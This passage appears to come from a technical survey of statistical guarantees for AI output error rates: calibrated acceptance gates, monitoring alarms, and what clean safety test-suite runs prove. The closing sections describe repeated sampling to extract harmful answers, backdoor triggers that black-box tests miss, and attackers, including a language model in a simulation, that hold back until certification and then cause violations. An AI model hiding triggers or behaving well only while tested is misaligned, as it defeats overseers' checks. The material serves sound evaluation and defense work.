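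The introduction presents the 47% as a breach of the error budget per group, but the results give the error rate over all accepted answers, which averaged 9.9%. Qwen's gate also exceeded 10% error in 11% of the splits when the mix did not change. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets of about 586 questions. Their design probably contributed too, because they chose the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the search, and they split a fixed pool in half, so a calibration half with few errors leaves more errors in the test half.

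### A 10% error rate inside a 1% average

Suppose the company sends 1,000 accepted replies, 100 of them in Portuguese. Ten of the Portuguese replies are wrong and all the others are correct. The error rate is 1% across all accepted replies but 10% for those in Portuguese. If Portuguese grows to 30% of accepted replies, the overall rate rises to 3%, even if the error rate in each language stays the same.

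If the average error rate is 1%, the error rate can be as high as 10% in a group with a tenth of the traffic and 2% in a group with half of it.

If every group meets the 1% target, the overall error rate does too, whatever the mix of groups, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. But certifying every group takes many more labels. With ten groups and δ split equally among them, each group needs 528 accepted replies without an error, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 for the overall claim. If the true error rate is 0.1% in every group, each group passes 59% of the time, and all ten pass only 0.5% of the time. Small groups also take longer to sample, so a language with ten accepted replies a day needs 53 days.

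### Thresholds arranged in a tree

Salem and colleagues propose a method that gives each group its own threshold and lets small groups fall back on larger ones. They arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within each subject. The method then works as follows:

1. Split δ equally among the groups in the tree. The science questions have five groups, so each gets 1%.
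2. Start with the smallest groups. For each one, find the loosest threshold at which the exact binomial bound meets the target.
3. Set aside the calibration questions that these thresholds accept, and calibrate the next larger group on the rest, since it will only receive such questions in use.
4. In use, try the question's smallest group first. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question doesn't pass it, try the next larger group. If no group accepts the question, hold it back.

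On test sets with an unchanged mix, the error rate did not exceed 10% in any of the 500 splits for Qwen or Llama. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to match the tree's coverage, the worst group exceeded the target about as often under both methods, in 1% of splits for Qwen. But an operator using a single threshold would not know in advance how strict to make it, while the tree method finds a safe setting automatically.

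The proof requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree, but the experiments reused the same data at every level. The fallback also weakens the guarantee, because a larger group's certificate covers the pooled answers from subgroups without their own certificates, not each subgroup separately. If Portuguese has too few labels for its own certificate, its replies are accepted using the threshold for all languages, and its error rate can again be far above the target. At a 1% target, the method could not have certified any of the difficulty levels, because each needs at least 459 accepted answers without an error and had only about 195 calibration questions.

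### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the chance of an error on any given input stays the same. If the company knows how much more common each kind of input has become, it can correct for this. Let w be the ratio of an input's frequency in the new traffic to its frequency in the calibration traffic. Then

accepted error rate in the new traffic = E[w·A·L] / E[w·A],

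where both averages run over the calibration traffic.

Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 accepted replies, with four errors among the 100 in Portuguese and two among the other 900. The observed error rate is 0.6%. If Portuguese makes up 30% of the new accepted traffic, each Portuguese reply gets a weight of 3 and each other reply a weight of 0.78, so the weighted error rate is 1.36%.

The binomial bound works only with whole cases, so the company keeps each calibration reply with a probability proportional to its weight. It keeps all 100 Portuguese replies and 26% of the others, about 333 in total. These are a random sample of the new traffic, so the ordinary bound applies to them. The correction discards two thirds of the labels. If Portuguese had been 1% of the calibration set, only about 33 replies would remain.

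Bai and Jin extend their e-value method to such shifts by replacing each count of cases with a sum of weights. The guarantee still holds only on average. Large weights make the results unstable, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that capping them generally introduces bias. The paper leaves finite-sample guarantees with estimated weights to future work.

The company can count how many messages are in Portuguese, but it can't use counts to find how much more common each possible message has become, because almost every message is unique. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator that has labeled cases from the old traffic and unlabeled ones from the new, and promises both a maximum accepted error rate and a minimum coverage on the new traffic. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on how much more common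 any message has become, no procedure can certify both promises for every shift within that limit, however many cases it has.

In 1,024 synthetic settings, Liu and colleagues' method certified a gate in 583 when given the exact ratio, but in only 8 when it estimated the ratio within categories fixed in advance. Neither version violated its guarantee, whereas a method that treated its estimates as exact did so significantly often in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method certified no gate.

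### When the model starts to err more often

Reweighting fails if the chance of an error on the same input changes. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the model. The same messages arrive, and the model writes the same drafts with the same scores, but every draft that promises 30 days is now wrong. Any calculation based on the messages, drafts and scores gives the same result as before, so the company needs new labels to detect the increase in errors.

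Some methods try to detect failures without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its method does so under assumptions about how the data change. The company could also assume that the error rate at most doubles and certify an error rate of at most 0.5% instead of 1%, which takes 598 replies without an error, but unlabeled data can't confirm that assumption.

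### New prompts and model versions

A new prompt or model version changes both the answers and the scores. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with one prompt and kept it for two others. With more formal wording, the error rate among accepted answers was 7.8%, close to the original 7.3%. With a step-by-step reasoning prompt, it was 20.3%, about twice the 10% target. Recalibrating the threshold for that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

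The company can run the new version on the old calibration messages, and employees then need to label only the accepted drafts that differ from drafts they have already checked. This is valid only if nobody used those messages to develop the new version.

When outputs are short labels, such as message topics, the company may not need new human labels. If the gate accepts the same messages as before and the new version changes 0.4% of the accepted labels, the error rate can rise by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the old version was certified at an error rate of at most 0.5%, the new version's rate is then at most 0.9%, which still supports a 1% claim.

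With a new version every month, the company issues twelve certificates a year. For all twelve to hold with 95% probability, each needs 546 accepted drafts without an error. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers rules for releasing a change based on offline test scores, without an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Releases made this way can't be used to check whether the rule keeps its promised limit on bad releases, so the paper recommends A/B testing a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise skip the test.

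### Certificates that hold at every check

A company that keeps labeling accepted outputs will want to check the error rate often, but the ordinary binomial bound is valid for only one check. The running product from the section on sample sizes is valid for any number of checks. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses it to choose a threshold while the system is running. The paper's example is a hospital where a language model, updated weekly, answers clinical questions and a program checks every answer against fixed rules.

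The method keeps one product for each of 15 candidate thresholds, all starting at 1. When a threshold would accept an answer, the method multiplies that threshold's product by 1 + λα if the answer is correct and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is wrong. It sets the bet size λ from earlier results. As before, the product is unlikely ever to get large if the threshold's true error rate is α or higher. With δ = 5%, the method certifies a threshold once its product reaches 600, and it uses the loosest certified threshold.

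Khosravi and Huo compared the gate with nine other methods on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, with targets from 5% to 30%. In 480 simulated streams, its error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the target. On school mathematics with a 5% target, the gate accepted 71.7% of the answers, and 2.6% of those were wrong. It also stayed within its targets in 100 streams built from four models that they fine-tuned between rounds.

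They then reordered the questions in 16 ways designed to mislead the methods. The gate's error rate again never exceeded its target, but the gate accepted nothing in 9 of the 16 orderings. The abstract nevertheless claims "non-refusing deployment on every cell".

The rule for setting λ makes the method very slow at strict targets. At a 1% target, λ is only about 0.01 as long as there are no errors, and a threshold needs about 62,700 correct answers in a row. With λ fixed at 0.505, as in the earlier example, it needs 1,270.

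The guarantee also assumes that stricter thresholds never have higher error rates, and that a safe threshold stays safe. Certificates last until the next planned restart, which revokes all of them. If the error rate rises before then, the gate can keep using a threshold that is no longer safe, so the company needs a separate alarm to detect such a rise.

### How long a rise from 1% to 3% takes to show

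If employees check 100 randomly chosen accepted replies every day, they find an average of one wrong reply a day at an error rate of 1% and three at 3%. One day's count is weak evidence about the error rate, because even at 1% they find three or more wrong replies on 8% of days.

The alarm can also use a running product. Each wrong reply multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct one by 0.97/0.99, about 0.98. While the true error rate is at or below 1%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the company starts the product on the day the rate rises to 3%, it reaches 20 after about 260 replies on average, or just under three days.

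The company doesn't know when the rise will come. While the rate is 1%, the product shrinks, and after 30 days it is so small that it takes about 24 days at 3% to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company has to raise the alarm level. At a level of 36,500, each restart has at most a 1 in 36,500 chance of ending in a false alarm. False alarms are then at least 36,500 checks apart on average, which is a year at 100 checks a day.

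| Method | Alarm level | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Average delay after a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product started on the day of the rise | 20 | at most a 5% chance ever | 2.6 days |
| Product started 30 days earlier | 20 | at most a 5% chance ever | 24 days |
| Product reset whenever it falls below 1 | 36,500 | at most one a year on average | 7.5 days |

If the gate sends 4,000 replies a day, the rise adds 80 wrong ones a day, or about 600 before the third alarm goes off. A rise to 2% would take about 25 days to detect, even with multipliers chosen for that rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also treats monitoring as a test with a limit on false alarms, and aims to shorten the detection delay.

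### Outcomes that the company sees for only some cases

Without random checks, the company gets most of its labels from drafts that the gate holds back, because employees read those. It learns of an error in an accepted reply only if someone reports it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve it. Suppose the company knows the outcome of 2,000 of 10,000 accepted replies, and 20 of those were wrong. The error rate among accepted replies could be anywhere from 0.2%, if the other 8,000 are all correct, to 80.2%, if they are all wrong.

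To narrow the range, the company has to assume something about the hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of an outcome in hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in observed cases, for a chosen Γ. If the company's replies all have the same recorded features, Γ = 2 puts the hidden error rate between 0.5% and 2.0%, and the overall rate between 0.6% and 1.8%. With Γ = 5, the overall rate could be as high as 4.0%. The company can't determine the right Γ from its records, so it has to justify its choice with other evidence.

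Mansouri applies the limit to the average loss in the worst share of cases and works out which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. These are the outcomes that are most uncertain and matter most to the loss, relative to the cost of finding them out. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known, he hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing them by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty from the hidden outcomes, compared with 16% for a random choice.

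If the company checks a random sample of accepted replies, it needs no Γ, because the outcomes it sees are chosen at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into the gate. An expert reviews every output below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. Each error found above the threshold counts 1/γ times and raises the threshold, and each error found below lowers it slightly. The method works even if the model, its scores and its error rate keep changing.

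The guarantee limits the share of the model's errors that escape review, not the error rate among accepted replies. If 400 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and 10% of those escape review, 40 wrong replies go out. That is 1% of accepted replies if the gate accepts 4,000 drafts, but 4% if it accepts 1,000.

The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. On average, the share of errors that escape is within (1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors) of its target, where η sets how far the threshold moves after each error. With η = 0.01 and γ = 5%, the margin after 400 errors is 30 percentage points, so up to 40% of errors could escape when the target is 10%. Reducing the margin to one point would take 12,000 errors, or 300,000 drafts at this error rate.

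## What zero failures in a test suite proves about rare failures and attacks

Some outputs, unlike a wrong refund date, are harmful enough that a developer wants them to be much rarer than 1 in 100. Developers look for them with safety test suites, which are collections of prompts that ask a model for things such as help with fraud or violence. A refusal counts as holding back the output, so the share of prompts that get a harmful answer is an accept-and-wrong rate. Developers often report that this share was zero.

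In July 2026, Kaur calculated what zero failures would prove on each of eight public test suites, without running any models. The audit applied the exact binomial bound to the number of prompts in each suite, treating the prompts as independent draws. For four of the suites, the table shows the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after a run with none, and how often such a run would happen at four true rates.

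| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Clean runs if the true rate is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 0% | 12% | 81% | 97.9% |

A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have no failures on StrongREJECT 73% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would usually have no failures on each of the four suites.

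The last row shows what 2,100 prompts could prove, but SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so a perfect score on it doesn't bound the rate of harmful answers. Another of the eight, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model wrongly refuses.

The unit of counting matters too. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, for which Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer from the published figures. That is the rate that matters in use, because a user receives one answer at a time.

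### Prompts unlike those in the suite

The bounds hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as the suite's. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to requests in Portuguese, and all the test prompts are in English. There will be no failures however many prompts the suite has, and the failure rate on Portuguese requests could be 100%. Kaur makes the general point that zero failures in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that links the test prompts to the prompts the model receives in use.

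Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were three to three and a half times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They could still be good tests of deliberate misuse, which may look quite different from ordinary use. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

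A small suite can support a strong claim if the developer can defend the link between the suite and real requests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real requests asks for something harmful, these requests resemble AdvBench's, and the model never gives a harmful answer to any other request. Zero failures on AdvBench would then limit harmful answers to 0.57% of 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1.7 million requests. Almost all of the claim's strength comes from the three assumptions.

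### One failure in a million

Without such assumptions, a developer who wants to certify a rate of at most 1 in a million with 95% confidence needs about 3 million independent cases without a failure, by the rule of three. At three minutes per case, checking them by hand would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years for one full-time employee. As with the 1% target, a model whose true rate is half the limit would fail the test 78% of the time.

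A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can produce many failures at scale. A chatbot with 10 million uses a day and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 fails about 100 times a day, but a suite of 2,100 prompts would have a 98% chance of finding no failures. Limiting failures to an average of one a day would require a rate of 1 in 10 million, and showing that the chatbot meets that rate would take about 30 million test cases without a failure.

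### Aircraft and reactor software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Levy and Perl give the limit for safety-critical aircraft functions such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours of operation. Supporting that limit by testing alone takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one test computer or 342 years on a thousand.

A reactor's shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so its limit is naturally stated as the probability that it fails when needed. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, then 29,956 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible.

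Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate its reliability. They argued that the requirements are often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In a 2011 retrospective, they traced the work to demands for failure probabilities below 1 in a billion per hour.

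Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined and rejected two ways to avoid the testing burden. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will become from the times between failures during debugging. These models need failure data, and a program that fails once in a billion hours produces almost none.

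The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. Testers would have to run both versions for billions of hours to rule this out. The repeated solutions to mathematics problems described earlier had the same weakness, since they often shared a mistake.

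Regulators approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, quotes a British aviation official admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The aviation standard DO-178 instead prescribes a strict, traceable development process, and Levy and Perl say that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure of software certified under it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

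### What a prior belief can add

An engineer may have reasons to trust a program before testing it, such as a simple design or a careful team. Bayes' rule combines this trust with the test results by multiplying the prior odds that the program is bad by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if the program is bad divided by their probability if it is good.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is 1 in a million, and otherwise thinks it is 1 in 10,000. A clean run of 2,100 prompts, meaning one with no failures, is 0.81 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the developer's confidence in the lower rate rises from 90% to 91.7%. Starting from even odds, the developer would need about 46,000 clean prompts to reach 99%. That number is enough only because the developer has ruled out every rate in between. If 2 in a million is also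 unacceptable, the 2,100 prompts barely help distinguish it from 1 in a million, because a clean run is 0.998 times as likely at the higher of those two rates.

A developer with no view of the failure rate may put a uniform prior on it. After n cases without a failure, the probability that the next n also have none is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A thousand hours without a failure thus give about even odds of another thousand, but little evidence about the next billion.

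Under Kaur's rule for deployment, a strong enough prior can replace testing. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1 to 100 before release. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.01% of prompts and a safe one on half as many. A developer who starts from even odds then needs 92,097 prompts without a failure. A developer who starts from odds of 1 to 100 needs none, so the decision is only as good as the reasons for the prior.

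### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model that refuses a prompt in a test might comply once in 20 tries or once in a billion, and the refusal doesn't show which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

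Their forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the riskiest prompt's probability of a harmful answer is written as 10 to the power of −x, then x shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if 1 test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in a million (x = 6) and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (x = 4), x has shrunk by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have x = 2.67, or a 0.2% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have x = 1.78, or a 1.7% chance.

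Jones and colleagues tested this pattern on prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They fitted it to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling many answers.

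In place of the missing data, Jones and colleagues assume that the pattern continues beyond the tested range, which they checked over at most three orders of magnitude. They also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the people writing them don't adapt to the model. The forecast has no confidence bound, so a developer can use it to decide where to look but not to replace the 3 million cases.

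Levy and Perl propose a different extrapolation for image recognition. Their method randomly alters an image many times, records the model's highest score for any wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores. It then estimates the probability of a misclassification from the tail of the fitted curve. On a normal curve, the probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in a billion. On a Student-t curve with ten degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails, it is about 27 in a million. 100 scores are usually too few to tell the two curves apart.

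The paper acknowledges that the certificate fails if the scores aren't normally distributed, which is often the case with random typing errors in text. It gives no measured result for its example, an emergency braking system with a limit of 1 in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper uses to average over images, would require about 2.3 billion billion images to meet that limit at 99% confidence, even with no failures.

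### Sampling from a less safe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter a copy of the model to give harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

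Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the copy. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

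The method assumes that the copy fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also has a second kind of failure, which occurs once in 1,000 tries, but the copy shows it only once in a million. A sample of 500 from the copy misses this failure 99.95% of the time, and the estimate is then 11 times too low. In the other 0.05% of cases, a single such answer has a weight of 1,000 and adds 200 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but it is nearly always too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the copy's word probabilities with the original's.

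They tested five small open models on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. The comparison can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, because ordinary sampling rarely finds a failure at those rates. The method also needs the model's weights and an accurate judge.

An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a close variant of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each prompt in 25 ways without trying to get around the refusals. For one prompt, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability for the Phi-4 model from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who wants a rate for real traffic therefore also needs a good sample of how people phrase their requests.

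### Evidence from internals and design

Other methods use the model's internal values. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating how often a small model produces a particular word when its inputs come from a known distribution. One searches for inputs that trigger the word and weights them as above. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search did best.

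Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, for words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They got the true values by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which is feasible because the models have only one, two or four layers. The input search often found no trigger for the rarest words and so estimated their probability as zero. An extrapolation that treats parts of the internal values as independent tended to overestimate the probabilities.

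Parulekar and Liu's method splits the rare event into steps. If one internal state in ten gets part of the way to the output, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for nine steps, the probability is 1 in a billion, but each step is common enough to measure. At each step, the method draws new internal states from a fitted distribution, so it assumes a good fit in place of the missing data. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that overestimates did better when underestimates counted much more.

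*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output from its structure without running it on any samples. So far this works for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

A developer can also limit failures through the design of the surrounding system. If ordinary code blocks any refund above $200, the language model can't pay out $5,000, whatever it writes. This assumes that the code is correct and that no other route to the payment exists, which engineers can check far more easily than the model's behavior. Formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, has also worked for neural networks, but only up to a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl. When the harm is the text itself, there may be no rule as simple as a refund limit to enforce.

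### Attackers choose the input

All the certificates so far average over a distribution of inputs, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from it. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts. If it always fails on the same few prompts, an attacker who finds one succeeds every time, and can share it with others. If it instead fails at random, with the same small probability on every prompt, the attacker simply keeps trying. The probability of at least one success in 100,000 independent tries is

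1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%,

and in 300,000 tries it is 95%. A limit of 100 tries per account lowers the chance to 0.1% for each account, but 1,000 accounts together are back at 63%. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so the independent case is a favorable one for the developer.

Angell and colleagues measured how repeated sampling affects the chance of getting a harmful answer to an undisguised request. When they took only the most likely answer to each StrongREJECT prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the prompts. With 10,000 random samples per prompt, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Errors by the judge may explain part of the increase, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for about 63% of prompts even if every answer were harmless.

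Developers hire people to attack the model, which is called red teaming. Kaur argues that a whole campaign then counts as one independent trial, since each attempt builds on the last. Suppose a team would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With fixed prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the team would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, an unsuccessful campaign only divides the odds by 1.5. Developers rarely publish these success rates, which they could estimate by running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe.

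### Models with hidden triggers

A model may also behave well except when its input contains a hidden trigger, which can be an ordinary condition that the tests rarely include. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker tested on few snowy roads but a customer drives in a snowy region.

Suppose a trigger that always makes the model fail occurs in 1 in 100,000 test inputs but in half of the inputs in use. A test with 2,100 inputs contains no trigger 98% of the time, and the model then looks exactly like a safe one. Srivastava proves a lower limit on the error of any estimate of the failure rate in use. In this example, any estimate is off by at least 12 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. Seeing the trigger at least once with 95% probability takes about 300,000 test inputs.

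Choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help if the trigger could be anywhere. Srivastava shows that 2,100 adaptive queries then find a trigger of this size at most 2.1% of the time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with realistic computing power can't detect some triggers without a secret key. These are worst-case theorems, and the paper doesn't measure how common such triggers are in real models.

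Access to the model's internals can help if a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal values, can recognize when the trigger is active. If the probe is right 95% of the time both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, about 1.2 million samples are enough, by Srivastava's formula, to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, since the bound is loose. But the samples have to come from real use, and the tester has to know how accurate the probe is, which is hard without examples of the trigger.

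### Attackers who wait for the certificate

An attacker who can tamper with a system may leave it alone until the test is over. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can rule this out if the certificate is permanent and nobody checks the system afterwards. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so any test that certifies good systems also certifies this one.

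The harm from an attack after certification grows in proportion to the time the gate runs without checks. Suppose the company's test certifies a good gate 80% of the time, and the gate then sends 4,000 replies a day for 30 days with no further checks. If an attacker raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3% right after certification, the expected number of additional wrong replies is 0.8 × 120,000 × 2.5%, or 2,400. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number if it still passes good gates 80% of the time.

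Singh tried this in simulations. In tasks where robots work together, an attacker who waited for the certificate caused violations of a safety distance in 34 of 36 later episodes. In simulated banking tasks, the attack added about two security violations for every four tasks a software agent carried out. Singh also told a language model to act as the attacker and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the test was over. It too concentrated its interference after certification.

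Singh's monitor keeps checking the system by updating a running statistic like the ones in the previous section, and it permanently withdraws the certificate when the evidence against the system becomes strong enough. Violations in excess of a preset rate can then grow only roughly with the square root of the number of cases, instead of in proportion to it. The monitor cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks against an attacker who could see its rule and the current value of its statistic. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because it stopped working once the monitor withdrew the certificate.
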